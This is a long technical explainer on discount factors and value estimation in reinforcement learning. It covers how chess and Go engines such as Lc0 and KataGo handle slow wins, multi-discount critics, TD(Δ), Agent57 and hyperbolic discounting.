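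Suppose one move gives checkmate at once and another wins slowly, with a value of 0.99. If the policy head gives them probabilities of 10% and 90%, the search visits the mate about 100 times and the slow win about 700 times, so the program plays the slow win. The values differ by only 0.01, too little to make up for the gap in probabilities. The policy head then learns to match the visit counts, which raises the mating move's probability only from 10% to about 12%.

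### Mate in 1 and mate in 40

Suppose White can force mate in 1 move in one position and in 40 moves in another. With γ = 1, both positions are worth 1. With γ = 0.99 per half-move, the mate in 1 is worth 0.99 and the mate in 40, which takes 79 half-moves, is worth about 0.45.

| Position | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced mate in 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Forced mate in 40 | 1 | 0.45 |
| An immediate 45% chance of winning, otherwise a draw | 0.45 | 0.45 |

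At γ = 0.99, a value of 0.45 could mean a certain win many moves away or a gamble about to be decided, with an expected result of 0.45. Without discounting (γ = 1), the value is always the expected result. But a forced win then has a value of 1 at every move until mate, so the value can't be used to judge how far away mate is.

Mixing probability with delay would also change how the engine plays. At γ = 0.99 it would turn down a certain mate in 40 for a gamble that wins at once half the time and otherwise draws, which is a mistake under the rules of chess. The discount helps more when the engine is losing, because being mated in 40 moves is worth −0.45 and being mated in 1 is worth −0.99. At γ = 1 a lost position is worth −1 however long the engine can delay mate.

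A discount factor much closer to 1 would distort the estimates less. At γ = 0.9999, the mate in 40 is worth 0.992, so the output is still close to the true winning chances. But a mate in 1 is then worth only 0.0002 more than a mate in 2, and a network's error is usually far larger than that.

MuZero uses γ = 1 in board games and 0.997 in Atari games. At 0.997, the mate in 40 would be worth 0.79. An Atari game can last 30 minutes, or 27,000 decisions at four frames each, so a reward at the end would have practically no weight at the start. This does less harm than it would in chess, because most Atari games award points along the way. The training target in board games is the final result, while in Atari it is the sum of the next few discounted rewards plus the search's discounted estimate of the rewards after those.

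### Narrow wins and slow wins

In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned to predict only who would win. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Commentators noticed that AlphaGo played slack moves when it was ahead, giving up points for no visible return.

A program that maximizes its chance of winning will give up points for a safer win. If one move has a 95% chance of winning by about 20 points and another has a 96% chance of winning by half a point, the program chooses the second. If both moves are equally likely to win, the value head rates them equally, regardless of the margin.

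Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source engine that volunteers built on AlphaZero's design. It became known for shuffling, or moving pieces back and forth in a won endgame instead of finishing it. In a June 2020 game against Stockfish 11, a leading engine that relies on fast and deep search, Lc0 was clearly winning by move 31 but took more than 180 more moves to checkmate. When Stockfish took over the winning side at move 31, it checkmated on move 52.

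AlphaZero's match against Stockfish was a poor test of this habit. Silver and colleagues allowed the engines to resign, and Stockfish did so once its evaluation had put it at least nine pawns behind for ten moves in a row. AlphaZero could therefore win without checkmating Stockfish.

### When every winning move scores 100%

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play without looking ahead. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the winning chances after each legal move, which gave about 15 billion estimates. The network learned to predict these estimates and played the move with the highest prediction. Its targets were Stockfish's forecasts rather than game results, but they did not depend on how long a forced win would take either. The largest version reached a rating of 2895 in fast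 games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

Stockfish measures a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted a score of x centipawns into a winning percentage of

100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368x))

and divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins. The top bin starts at about 99.2%, which corresponds to a lead of 13 pawns, and all larger leads have the same target. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves instead of a centipawn score, and the researchers set all of these to 100%. Finer bins could separate a lead of 15 pawns from a lead of 20, but a mate in 3 and a mate in 5 would still have the same target.

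The researchers call the resulting behaviour indecisiveness. In one game against a person rated 2145, a small version of the network could force mate in 3 with one knight check or in 5 with another. Both moves fell into the top bin, and it played the slower one, which still forced mate. But the network's only input is the current position, and it keeps no record of its plan, so on the next move it may start on a different way of winning. It can keep switching until it makes a mistake or the position repeats. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* points out that even with a king and rook against a lone king, the program may switch between winning lines and never give mate.

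Ruoss and colleagues added a rule for positions where the network gives each of its top five moves a winning chance above 99%. If Stockfish also rates them as winning, the program plays the one Stockfish rates highest, which keeps it to one consistent plan. Another rule lowers a move's predicted winning chance to 50% if the move would repeat a position for the third time. Both rules help, but the program then relies on Stockfish's search to finish its games.

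The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons but don't settle on any of them. One is that people tend to resign hopeless positions while many programs play on, so the network has to finish the win against them.

An engine's display can hide this kind of saturation. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) gives the formula that this version of Leela Chess Zero used to convert its value q into centipawns, 90 × tan(1.5637541897q). The engine displays a value of 0.9 as a lead of 5.5 pawns, 0.99 as 40 pawns and 1 as 128 pawns. The jump from 40 to 128 pawns reflects a rise of only 0.01 in the expected result, and it doesn't show that mate is near.

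### Adding outputs for draws, length and score

Designers can recover the missing information with additional outputs and leave the value undiscounted.

Leela Chess Zero's *Neural network topology* describes two kinds of value head. The older kind outputs a single number between −1 and 1, and the current kind outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The win probability minus the loss probability gives the older kind's value. A value of 0.4 can mean a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of drawing, or a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing. Only the current kind distinguishes a safe position from a risky one, and neither kind shows how long the game will last.

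Lc0's moves-left head, added in version 0.25, fills this gap. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) describes its output as the number of half-moves remaining in the game. Training compares the head's prediction with how much longer the recorded game lasted. The head therefore learns how long the engine usually takes to win, which may be much longer than the shortest mate. If the engine tends to shuffle for 100 moves, an accurate prediction includes those moves.

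During search, Leela Chess Zero adds a small bonus to a move's score if the move is expected to shorten a win or prolong a loss. According to its *Engine parameters*, the bonus is at most 0.03 by default and applies only when the absolute value of Q is above 0.80, so the expected game length has no effect while the game is still open.

The size of the bonus depends on how much a move shortens or lengthens the game. For its match in season 26 of TCEC, a championship for chess engines, Leela Chess Zero kept the threshold of 0.80 and set the slope to 0.0027 per half-move. At that rate, a move that shortens a win by four half-moves gains up to about 0.01, and the bonus reaches its default limit at 11 half-moves.

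This limit is the main difference from a discount. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 78 half-moves lowers the value of a certain win from 0.99 to 0.45, which can outweigh a large difference in winning chances. A bonus of 0.03 mostly affects the choice between moves that win almost equally often, though it can still lead the engine to choose a quick win with a 2% risk of a draw over a slower but certain one. The value head still outputs an expected result, so an observer can read the chance of winning and the expected length separately.

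The developers also planned to use the moves-left head while generating training games. They hoped the network would then learn to avoid shuffling even when the search does not use the head's predictions.

*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) uses similar outputs for a game in which the players' secondary aim is to win quickly. The network predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, along with the number of moves remaining. The search converts these predictions into a value based on how the outcome ranks among the others. The designers therefore only have to rank the outcomes, such as a quick win above a slow win and a slow win above a draw, without choosing a discount or the size of a bonus. The conversion can also change during training without making the network's predictions wrong, because the network predicts the result and length of the game rather than their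 value.

In Go, the expected result leaves out the margin of victory. KataGo, an open-source engine that David Wu released in 2019, also predicts the final score, and its search maximizes the expected result plus a smaller term for the score. This term rises fastest around the score the engine currently expects and levels off further away. The engine therefore favors keeping its points over taking risks for a huge win. The score term discourages slack moves by rewarding larger wins, but it doesn't reward faster ones.

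Endgame tablebases give exact results instead of estimates for positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. An engine can look up whether a position is won and which moves keep the win. Gaviota, the tablebase that Haque and colleagues used, also gives the depth to mate, which is the number of half-moves to mate when the winner plays as fast as possible and the loser holds out as long as possible. It is 1 for a mate in 1 and 79 for a mate in 40. Syzygy, another widely used tablebase, instead stores the distance to the next capture or pawn move. This is enough to make progress under the 50-move rule, though not always by the shortest route. With eight or more pieces, the engine relies on its own search and network.

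### Whether slow wins matter

Under the rules of chess, a win on move 200 counts as much as a win on move 30. Some players therefore see nothing wrong with shuffling, since an engine designed to win quickly is no longer maximizing only its result. If long games waste computing time, organizers can stop them once the outcome is clear. In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length*, Brian Richardson reports that the moves-left head doesn't seem to make Lc0 stronger but does make it less likely to drag out wins.

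This argument assumes that the win is safe. If an engine has a 0.1% chance per move of making a mistake that gives up the win, it fails to convert about 1% of its wins over ten extra moves and 18% over 200. This is the survival reading of a discount, except that the risk is real and affects the results of the training games. A value head trained at γ = 1 can therefore learn that long wins are worth slightly less. But here one extra move lowers the value by only about 0.001, which is hard for a network to learn.

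Haque and colleagues measured how often Lc0 makes such mistakes in three-piece and four-piece endgames, using all positions in which a wrong move could change the outcome. They did not count a slow winning move as a mistake. With a strong network and 400 simulations per move, Lc0 made no mistakes with three pieces. With four pieces, it made 714 in about 20.6 million positions, or about one in 29,000. The policy head alone made 47,581 in the same four-piece positions, or about one in 430.

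A high value did not always mean a safe win. In one position, two king moves won and another only drew, but the value head gave the drawing move 0.91 and the winning moves 0.85 and 0.39. The search needed about 12,000 simulations to settle on a winning move.

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller found that a later version of Lc0, playing without search, sometimes threw away wins even when it was far ahead. With a king and queen against a lone king, it did this in 0.96% of winning positions, compared with 0.1% for Stockfish's network. With a king, queen and rook against a king and pawn, Lc0's rate was 1.14%. When the researchers retested four endgames with a search of up to 400 positions per move, both engines made far fewer mistakes.

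Slow wins in simple endgames are therefore a small risk for an engine with a good search, but a considerable one for a network that plays without search. However, both studies tested single moves, not whole games. Haque and colleagues do not determine how often an engine would reach the 50-move limit by making moves that keep the win but take it further from mate.

Slow wins are a bigger problem for people who use engines to study the game. In the forum thread *Endgame analysis*, a user advised against using one generation of Lc0 networks for study because, when there were many ways to win, they might not search for the best one and could even fail to win. A list of moves that all score close to 1 does little to help a student learn how to win an endgame. Lc0's developers also considered these users and suggested showing them the predicted number of moves left.

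## Critics trained at several discounts

A critic can estimate values at several discounts at once, and comparing these estimates gives some idea of when the agent expects its rewards. For example, a reward 50 steps away adds almost nothing to the value at γ = 0.9 but 61% of its size to the value at γ = 0.99. The extra estimates supplement a single value much as a moves-left head supplements a chess engine's value head.

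### One head per discount, or the discount as an input

Fedus and colleagues gave one network ten heads, each with its own γ, up to 0.99. The network turns the game screen into features, and each head computes its Q values from those features with a single layer, so extra heads add little computation. All heads learn from the same transitions, but each has its own training target. The agent can act on the head with the largest γ or on a weighted sum of all the heads' Q values, which can approximate hyperbolic discounting.

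Heads cover only the discounts chosen before training. γ-nets (Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues, 2019, *Gamma-Nets*) avoid this limit by taking the discount as an input, so they cover the whole trained range. For each transition, the algorithm picks several discounts, computes a TD error for each, and adds up the updates.

If the algorithm draws γ evenly from 0 to 0.99, 91% of the draws have horizons under 10 steps, compared with about 9% if it draws the horizon evenly from 1 to 100 steps. Sherstan and colleagues recommend drawing half the discounts each way and giving the network both γ and the horizon as inputs.

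Values at high discount factors are usually larger, so their errors can dominate updates to the shared weights. To limit this, Sherstan and colleagues multiply the loss at each discount factor γ by 1−γ. This clearly reduced errors on the Atari game Centipede. On most of the other games they tested, it reduced errors at short horizons but increased them at longer ones.

The single network was compared with separate predictors, each trained at one fixed discount. When predicting the speed of a robot arm's shoulder joint, the single network had lower errors at three of four discounts and an 8% higher error at γ = 0.99. On Centipede, it was slightly less accurate than the separate predictors. Interpolating between two separate predictors also gave better estimates than the single network at the discounts in between, so someone who needs only a few horizons can use separate predictors without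 losing accuracy.

### Learning the differences directly

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, train a critic on the differences between values at successive discounts. They call the method TD(Δ). Take two discounts, γ₁ < γ₂, and let V₁ and V₂ be the values of one policy at these discounts. The critic learns V₁ in the usual way, and it also learns the difference

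W(s) = V₂(s) − V₁(s).

A learning rule for W follows from the two Bellman equations:

V₂(s) = E[ r + γ₂V₂(s′) ]

V₁(s) = E[ r + γ₁V₁(s′) ]

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one removes r, because both discounts count the immediate reward in full. Replacing V₂(s′) with V₁(s′) + W(s′) then gives

W(s) = E[ (γ₂ − γ₁)V₁(s′) + γ₂W(s′) ].

The difference W = V₂ − V₁ satisfies a Bellman equation with the discount γ₂, in which (γ₂ − γ₁)V₁(s′) replaces the reward. For a steady reward of 1 per step and discounts of 0.9 and 0.99, V₁ is 10 and W is 90. The right-hand side of the equation is 0.09 × 10 + 0.99 × 90, which is also 90.

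Designers can add more discounts in the same way, and the components sum to the value at the highest discount. By default, Romoff and colleagues repeatedly halve the longest horizon, so a critic with a horizon of 100 steps also has components for 50, 25 and so on.

Splitting the value into components helps only if the components are trained differently. Romoff and colleagues prove that a linear critic learns exactly the same values as with ordinary TD learning if all components have the same learning rate and the same product γλ, which sets how fast the weights on later TD errors shrink. Short-horizon components can use fewer real rewards before relying on the critic's own estimate, which reduces variance, but their errors feed into the longer-horizon components.

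PPO combined with TD(Δ) scored significantly higher than ordinary PPO on five of nine Atari games, with ten runs per game. On Hero, one of the five, the average score rose from 21,038 to 29,074. A control version of PPO with the same extra outputs did not match these gains, so the additional parameters do not explain them. Two games showed no clear difference, and TD(Δ) did much worse on the other two, including Zaxxon, where it averaged 396 compared with 7,366 for PPO.

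Zaxxon and Wizard of Wor, the two games where scores fell, give about one reward per 100 steps, while four of the five games where scores rose give more than eleven. Romoff and colleagues suggest that relying on short-horizon components can slow learning when rewards are rare. Using only two components and lengthening the shorter horizon returned both games' scores to about PPO's level.

### What the difference between two heads measures

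An observer can also compute W from two ordinary heads by subtracting one output from the other. If the heads use discounts of 0.99 and 0.9, the difference weights a reward t steps away by 0.99ᵗ − 0.9ᵗ.

| Steps until the reward | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
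| 25 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 300 | practically 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the difference, the weight on a reward is zero if the reward is immediate, peaks at about 0.71 near 25 steps, and then falls slowly. The first ten rewards carry 65% of the total weight in the 0.9 head but 3% in the difference. The 0.9 head therefore mostly shows the near-term rewards the agent expects, and the difference mostly shows later ones.

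Suppose the agent will run through a fire 2 steps from now and lose 20 points, on its way to a reward of 100 that is 40 steps away.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 20 in 2 steps | −16.2 | −19.6 | −3.4 |
| Reward of 100 in 40 steps | 1.5 | 66.9 | 65.4 |
| Value of the state | −14.7 | 47.3 | 62.0 |

The two heads' estimates even have opposite signs. An observer with only the 0.99 head could not distinguish this state from a safe one with a reward of 50 in 5 steps, which has almost the same value, 47.5. But for the safe state, the 0.9 head outputs 29.5, only 18 less than the 0.99 head. With both heads, the observer can tell that the agent in the first state expects a loss soon and a larger gain later.

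Romoff and colleagues plotted the components of a trained agent over one episode in each of two games. The longest-horizon component started to fall well before the agent lost a life, while the shortest-horizon one kept tracking near-term events. They suggest that someone running an agent in the real world could use the components to judge how long it must keep going before it reaches most of its rewards, or whether the later rewards justify continuing.

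Two heads are not enough to recover a full reward timeline, because the difference between their estimates separates rewards by delay only coarsely. It gives at least half its peak weight to every reward between 5 and 103 steps away. Closer discounts narrow this range somewhat relative to the delay at the peak, but they also lower the peak. With discounts of 0.98 and 0.99, the weight peaks at only 0.25, near 69 steps, and stays above half of that from 16 to 190 steps. Errors in the two heads then matter more, because the errors do not shrink with the weights.

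In an endless task, the difference also includes the gap between the two heads' offsets, which is 90 if the agent's average reward is 1 per step. As with a single critic, the observer can remove this gap by subtracting the average difference over the states the agent visits.

The observer must convert both heads to reward units before subtracting. Even then, a limited output range can make the difference wrong. Fedus and colleagues used categorical heads with a support that ends at 10. A steady reward of 0.2 per step is worth 2 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.99, but the 0.99 head can output at most 10, so the difference would be 8 instead of 18.

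### Whether the heads evaluate the same policy

Subtracting one head's value estimate from another's isolates later rewards only if both heads predict returns under the same policy. In Q-learning they may not, because each head can build its target from the next action with the highest estimated value at its own discount.

Suppose an agent can have 10 points in 1 step or 20 points in 20 steps, but not both.

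| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 10 points | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Wait for the 20 points | 2.4 | 16.4 |

If the agent acts on the 0.99 head, it waits. Two heads that evaluate this policy output 2.4 and 16.4, a difference of about 14. If each head instead estimates the value of acting optimally under its own discount, they output 9.0 and 16.4, a difference of only 7.4. An observer who saw the 9.0 would conclude that the agent expects a sizeable reward soon, although it is about to turn that reward down.

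For accurate heads, the error always has the same direction. No policy has a higher value at γ = 0.9 than the one that is best at γ = 0.9. If the agent follows the 0.99 head, a 0.9 head that computes values for its own best actions can therefore only overstate the short-horizon value of the agent's policy. Subtracting its output from the 0.99 head's output can then only understate the rest of that policy's value.

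Several methods use one policy for all discounts. Sherstan and colleagues trained their networks on the play of agents that had finished learning. Romoff and colleagues derived TD(Δ) for a single policy, and in their Atari tests all components learned from the current actor's play. *Composite Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and Boedecker, 2019) adapted TD(Δ) to agents that learn from stored experience. This version, TD3(Δ), uses one policy because every component's target uses the next action that the same actor would choose, which is the actor that maximizes the value at the highest discount.

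Samiei and colleagues' ten critics also share a policy. They learn with Expected SARSA, a variant of TD learning that averages the values of the next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one, instead of taking the maximum.

In *Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026), each head instead takes the maximum over its own Q values. Each of the four networks trained on Atari in *Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) does the same. In that paper's robot tasks, the four critics share one actor.

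The agent of Fedus and colleagues is harder to classify. Their formula for combining the heads requires the values at all discounts to be for a single policy, and they define the values that way. But they train the heads with standard Q-learning and do not specify which next action each head's target uses, so subtracting one head from another may not isolate the effect of the discount.

An observer can check whether the heads evaluate the same policy by comparing their highest-valued actions. If these actions match in every state that the agent can reach by following them, the heads evaluate the same policy in those states. If they don't match, the observer can freeze the agent, record its play and train new heads on the recording. Sherstan and colleagues did this for Atari, using saved activations from a trained agent's last hidden layer as inputs to a small separate network. This method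 requires access to the agent and its rewards but not to the original training code, and the observer can choose the discounts.

### Whether several discounts improve play

Fedus and colleagues added their heads to Rainbow, a version of DQN that combines several later improvements. An agent that acted on the hyperbolic combination of the heads beat Rainbow in 14 of 19 randomly chosen Atari games, with three runs per game.

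Fedus and colleagues then trained an agent with the same heads but had it act only on the head with the largest γ. It did nearly as well, so most of the gain does not come from choosing actions with hyperbolic discounting. They attribute the gain to the heads' role as an auxiliary task, an extra prediction problem that helps the shared layers learn useful features. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) gives the same reason for predicting returns at several horizons.

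Across the 60 games in the final table, the agent that acted on a single head scored higher than Rainbow on 39, lower on 18 and the same on 3. It scored 64,985 on Seaquest, compared with Rainbow's 11,792, and 889 on Private Eye, compared with Rainbow's 21,591. With three runs per game, some of these differences may be due to chance.

The heads worked poorly with prioritized replay, which makes an agent learn more often from stored transitions with large TD errors. When Fedus and colleagues added it to a simpler agent with several heads, performance dropped on four of ten games. Prioritized replay had helped the original single-discount Rainbow on three of those four.

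A likely cause is that each transition's priority was the average of the TD errors over all heads. If the head that chooses the actions has an error of 5 and the other nine have none, the average is only 0.5. In preliminary runs, using only the error of the head with the largest γ seemed to work better.

Another problem with shared layers, according to Che and colleagues, is that the longest-horizon head influences them too much. In their simplified model, with the settings from their Atari experiments, a head at γ = 0.99 influences the shared features 11.6 times as strongly as one at γ = 0.9. They therefore train four separate networks, with horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each network passes its hidden activations to the one with the next longer horizon, but training errors do not flow back. Only the network with the longest horizon chooses actions.

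This agent beat a single-discount baseline on 40 of 57 Atari games, with four runs each. Its mean score was 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the baseline. Letting training errors flow back between the networks lowered the score by 10 percentage points, and setting all four discounts to 0.99 lowered it by 6. A single network with the same number of parameters scored 13 points lower, so size explains little of the gain.

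### Letting the game score choose the discount

An agent can also learn several policies with different discount factors and test which one scores best. *Never Give Up* (2020) introduced a DeepMind agent with a family of policies, each with its own discount factor and bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Policies with a large bonus have lower discount factors, because the bonus arrives often and varies little in size. The policy without a bonus has the highest discount factor, so it comes closest to maximizing the undiscounted score.

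Agent57 (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) has 32 policies, with discounts from 0.99 to 0.9999. At 15 decisions a second, their horizons range from 7 seconds to 11 minutes. Its predecessor played all policies equally often, but Agent57 chooses between them with a bandit algorithm, a method for repeatedly picking among options whose payoffs are unknown. The algorithm picks a policy at the start of each episode and treats the undiscounted game score as the payoff. Because the policies change during training, it uses only recent episodes.

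The game Skiing shows why several discounts help. The player skis through a series of gates and gets a single reward at the end, based on the total time plus five seconds for each missed gate. With a fixed discount of 0.9999, the older agent R2D2 could beat the human benchmark on Skiing, but that discount made it very unstable across the full set of games. Agent57 could use a high discount on Skiing and lower ones elsewhere. It was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, although it needed 78 billion frames to do so on Skiing.

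To test the choice of discount separately, Badia and colleagues gave R2D2 a bandit algorithm and a range of discounts but no exploration bonus. This agent beat the human benchmark on 54 games, compared with 52 for the same agent with one discount. They also tracked which of Agent57's policies scored best during training. On Skiing, a policy with a high discount soon scored best, while on Gravitar and Beam Rider the best policy shifted from a low discount with a large bonus to a higher discount with a smaller bonus.

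Agent57's value estimates are poorly suited to subtraction because they belong to policies that can differ in discount, bonus and behaviour. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which builds on Agent57, confirms that the agent optimizes each policy for its own discount. Agent57 estimates game reward and bonus with separate networks, so an observer can leave the bonus out. However, the game-reward estimates still belong to different policies, and the observer has to undo the compression of their scale before subtracting them.

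### Mixing discounts from state to state

Two methods from 2026 combine values at several discounts whenever the agent acts, with weights that depend on the state. Samiei and colleagues use a gate, a small network that weights each of their ten critics. They trained the agent on three grid tasks in a row, for 4,000 episodes each, without telling it which discount suited each task. The agent earned between 36 and 40 points per episode, comparable to the scores of agents trained with the best single discount for each task.

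The gate did not always find a good discount. In five runs of the last task, where the prize disappears, it gave more weight to discounts that had done worse on their own. The agent still learned to reach the prize in every run, but it collected the task's smaller rewards less consistently.

Samiei and colleagues train the gate so that the critics' combined value satisfies the undiscounted Bellman equation. An accurate critic at γ = 1 would satisfy that equation on its own, so the gate's weights do not directly measure how far ahead the task requires the agent to look. Weight on lower discounts may instead show which critics have learned well so far.

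Albelaihi and Altahhan use a fixed rule instead of a trained gate. Their agent has five heads, with discounts from 0.7 to 0.99. The rule gives more weight to the long-horizon heads when one action looks clearly better than the others, and to the short-horizon heads when the actions look about equal. In two tasks with delayed rewards, episodes were 6.0% and 2.1% shorter over all of training than with the best single-discount method. In each of the other six tasks in that comparison, at least one single-discount method did better. The single-discount methods had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best discount for each one after seeing the results.

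Albelaihi and Altahhan also measure the gap between the highest and lowest head values and propose it as a sign of uncertainty. But accurate heads should give different values when their discounts differ. With a steady reward of −1 per step, the correct values are −3.3 at γ = 0.7 and −100 at γ = 0.99, a gap of 96.7 with no uncertainty. In their experiments, the gap grew during training while the agent's choices became more decisive, as one would expect if the heads started near zero and gradually learned their different values.

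Differences in scale can also distort training when the actor learns how to weight the critic's heads. *Representation over Routing* (2026) analyses a version of PPO in which the critic has one head per discount and the actor learns from a weighted average of the heads' advantages. Giving more weight to a head whose advantage is above this average raises the average. Training can therefore shift weight towards the head with the largest advantage, even if that advantage is large only because of the head's discount.

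## Hyperbolic discounting

An exponential discount lowers a reward's weight by the same percentage at every step. Hyperbolic discounting instead gives a reward t steps away the weight

1/(1+kt),

where k is a positive constant that sets how fast the weight falls. According to Fedus and colleagues, many experiments have found that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in roughly this way.

| Steps until the reward | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | Exponential, γ = 0.975 |
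|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.000003 |

The hyperbola falls faster at first and more slowly later. At k = 0.05, the weight halves in the first 20 steps, but the next halving takes 40 steps and the one after that takes 80.

The effective horizon of this curve grows with the delay. Between delays of t and t+1 steps, the weight shrinks as it would under an exponential with a horizon of 1/k + t + 1 steps. At k = 0.05, the horizon is 21 steps at the start and 121 at a delay of 100. The weights also add up to infinity. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 79 over 1,000 steps and 125 over 10,000, and each further tenfold increase adds about 46. Fedus and colleagues therefore consider only tasks that end.

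### Preference reversal

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a common pattern in human choices. Many people would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 dollars in 30 days. Thirty days later, they would rather have the 100 dollars immediately than wait a day for the 110.

Hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.2 per day produces this reversal:

| Days until the 100 dollars | Value of the 100 dollars | Value of 110 dollars a day later |
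|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 34.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 83.3 | 78.6 |
| 0 | 100 | 91.7 |

A hyperbolic agent values the larger reward more when the smaller one is over five days away, and less when it is closer than that. An exponential agent makes the same choice however far away the rewards are. It waits if γ is above 0.909 and takes the 100 dollars if γ is lower.

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that only exponential discounting rules out such reversals when a reward's weight depends only on its delay. Lattimore and Hutter derive this from a more general condition. An agent sticks to its plans in every environment only if tomorrow's weights on future dates are today's weights on the same dates multiplied by a single constant. If weights depend only on delay, tomorrow's weight on each date also equals today's weight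 on the date before it. Each weight must then be the same multiple of the one before it, which gives γᵗ.

Changing plans can reduce the reward an agent collects. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can stop at any step n and collect n/(n+1), so the reward grows slightly with each step it waits. An agent with a sharp cutoff, which counts the current and next rewards in full and ignores everything later, always plans to stop at the next step, so it never stops and collects nothing. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05, by contrast, plans to stop at the fourth step and does so. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that the loss from changing plans is small if the weights nearly meet their condition.

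An agent that knows its preferences will change can plan for this by treating its future selves as other players in a game and choosing the best action given what they will do. Such a game can have several solutions. The stopping example has two, which yield 1/2 and 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter consider this another reason to prefer consistent discounts.

### Uncertain hazards

Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that if γ is the probability of surviving each step, uncertainty about that probability can produce hyperbolic discounting. Let λ be the hazard rate, the risk of failure per unit of time. If λ is constant and known, the probability of surviving for t steps is e^(−λt). This equals γᵗ with γ = e^(−λ), so the agent should discount exponentially. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a lender who should charge interest that matches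 the borrower's risk of default.

If the agent doesn't know λ, it should average the survival probability over the values λ might have. Sozou used an exponential prior, p(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has a mean of k and makes low hazards more likely than high ones. The average is

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity.

A simpler case with two possible hazards shows why the curve flattens. Suppose the chance of surviving each step is 0.9 in half of all episodes and 0.99 in the other half. The average chance of surviving the first step is 0.945. After 50 steps, nearly all surviving episodes are of the safer kind, so the average chance of surviving the next step rises to 0.989. With the exponential prior, the expected hazard after t steps of survival is k/(1+kt). At k = 0.05, it falls from 5% per step to 0.8% after 100 steps.

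Other priors give other discount curves. If every hazard from 0 to k is equally likely, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). Schultheis and colleagues use a gamma prior, which has two parameters, α and β, and includes the exponential prior as a special case. It gives the weight 1/(1 + t/β)^α. If rewards are bounded and α is above 1, the value of an endless task is finite.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that Sozou's model explains why someone would choose differently in two separate problems, one with near rewards and one with distant rewards, but not why people change their minds. A person who waits 30 days without losing the rewards has learned that the hazard is probably low. In the example with k = 0.2, the chance of surviving the 31st day is then 7/7.2, or 97%. The 110 dollars are therefore worth 106.9 dollars, and the person should keep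 waiting.

Their own explanation is uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. They imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are a bigger meal but will probably ripen later, though either fruit may ripen early. The bird first chooses the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. As days pass without ripe fruit, an early meal becomes less likely, which lowers the value of the blackberries more than that of the raspberries. At some point the bird does better by switching to the raspberries.

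### Why one Bellman equation is not enough

The Bellman equation multiplies the next state's value by the same γ at every step. Hyperbolic discounting would need a different factor for each delay, but V(s′) already combines the rewards at all delays into a single number, so those factors can't be applied separately.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, tested TD learning with the hyperbolic formula. The agent discounted hyperbolically when it spent the whole delay in one state, but exponentially when they split the same delay into a chain of one-step states. For a ten-step delay and k = 1, applying the formula once gives a weight of 1/11, while applying it at each of the ten steps gives (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1/1,000.

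One way to produce hyperbolic discounting is to have a set of small learners, each with its own exponential discount, vote on what to do. With discount factors drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the average of their discount curves approaches 1/(1+t), because the integral of γᵗ from 0 to 1 is 1/(t+1). With 200 learners, the fit to a hyperbola was almost perfect (R² = 0.9999). The method also worked on a chain of states, but only if each learner kept its own value estimates. When all the learners shared one table of values, the discounting became exponential again.

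Fedus and colleagues extend this idea to any k and to deep networks. They write the hyperbola as a weighted integral of exponentials,

1/(1+kt) = ∫ w(γ) γᵗ dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1),

where γ runs from 0 to 1. The weights w(γ) are Sozou's prior rewritten in terms of γ instead of λ. Because a value is a sum of weighted rewards, the same weights combine the values of any one policy:

Q_hyperbolic(s, a) = ∫ w(γ) Q_γ(s, a) dγ.

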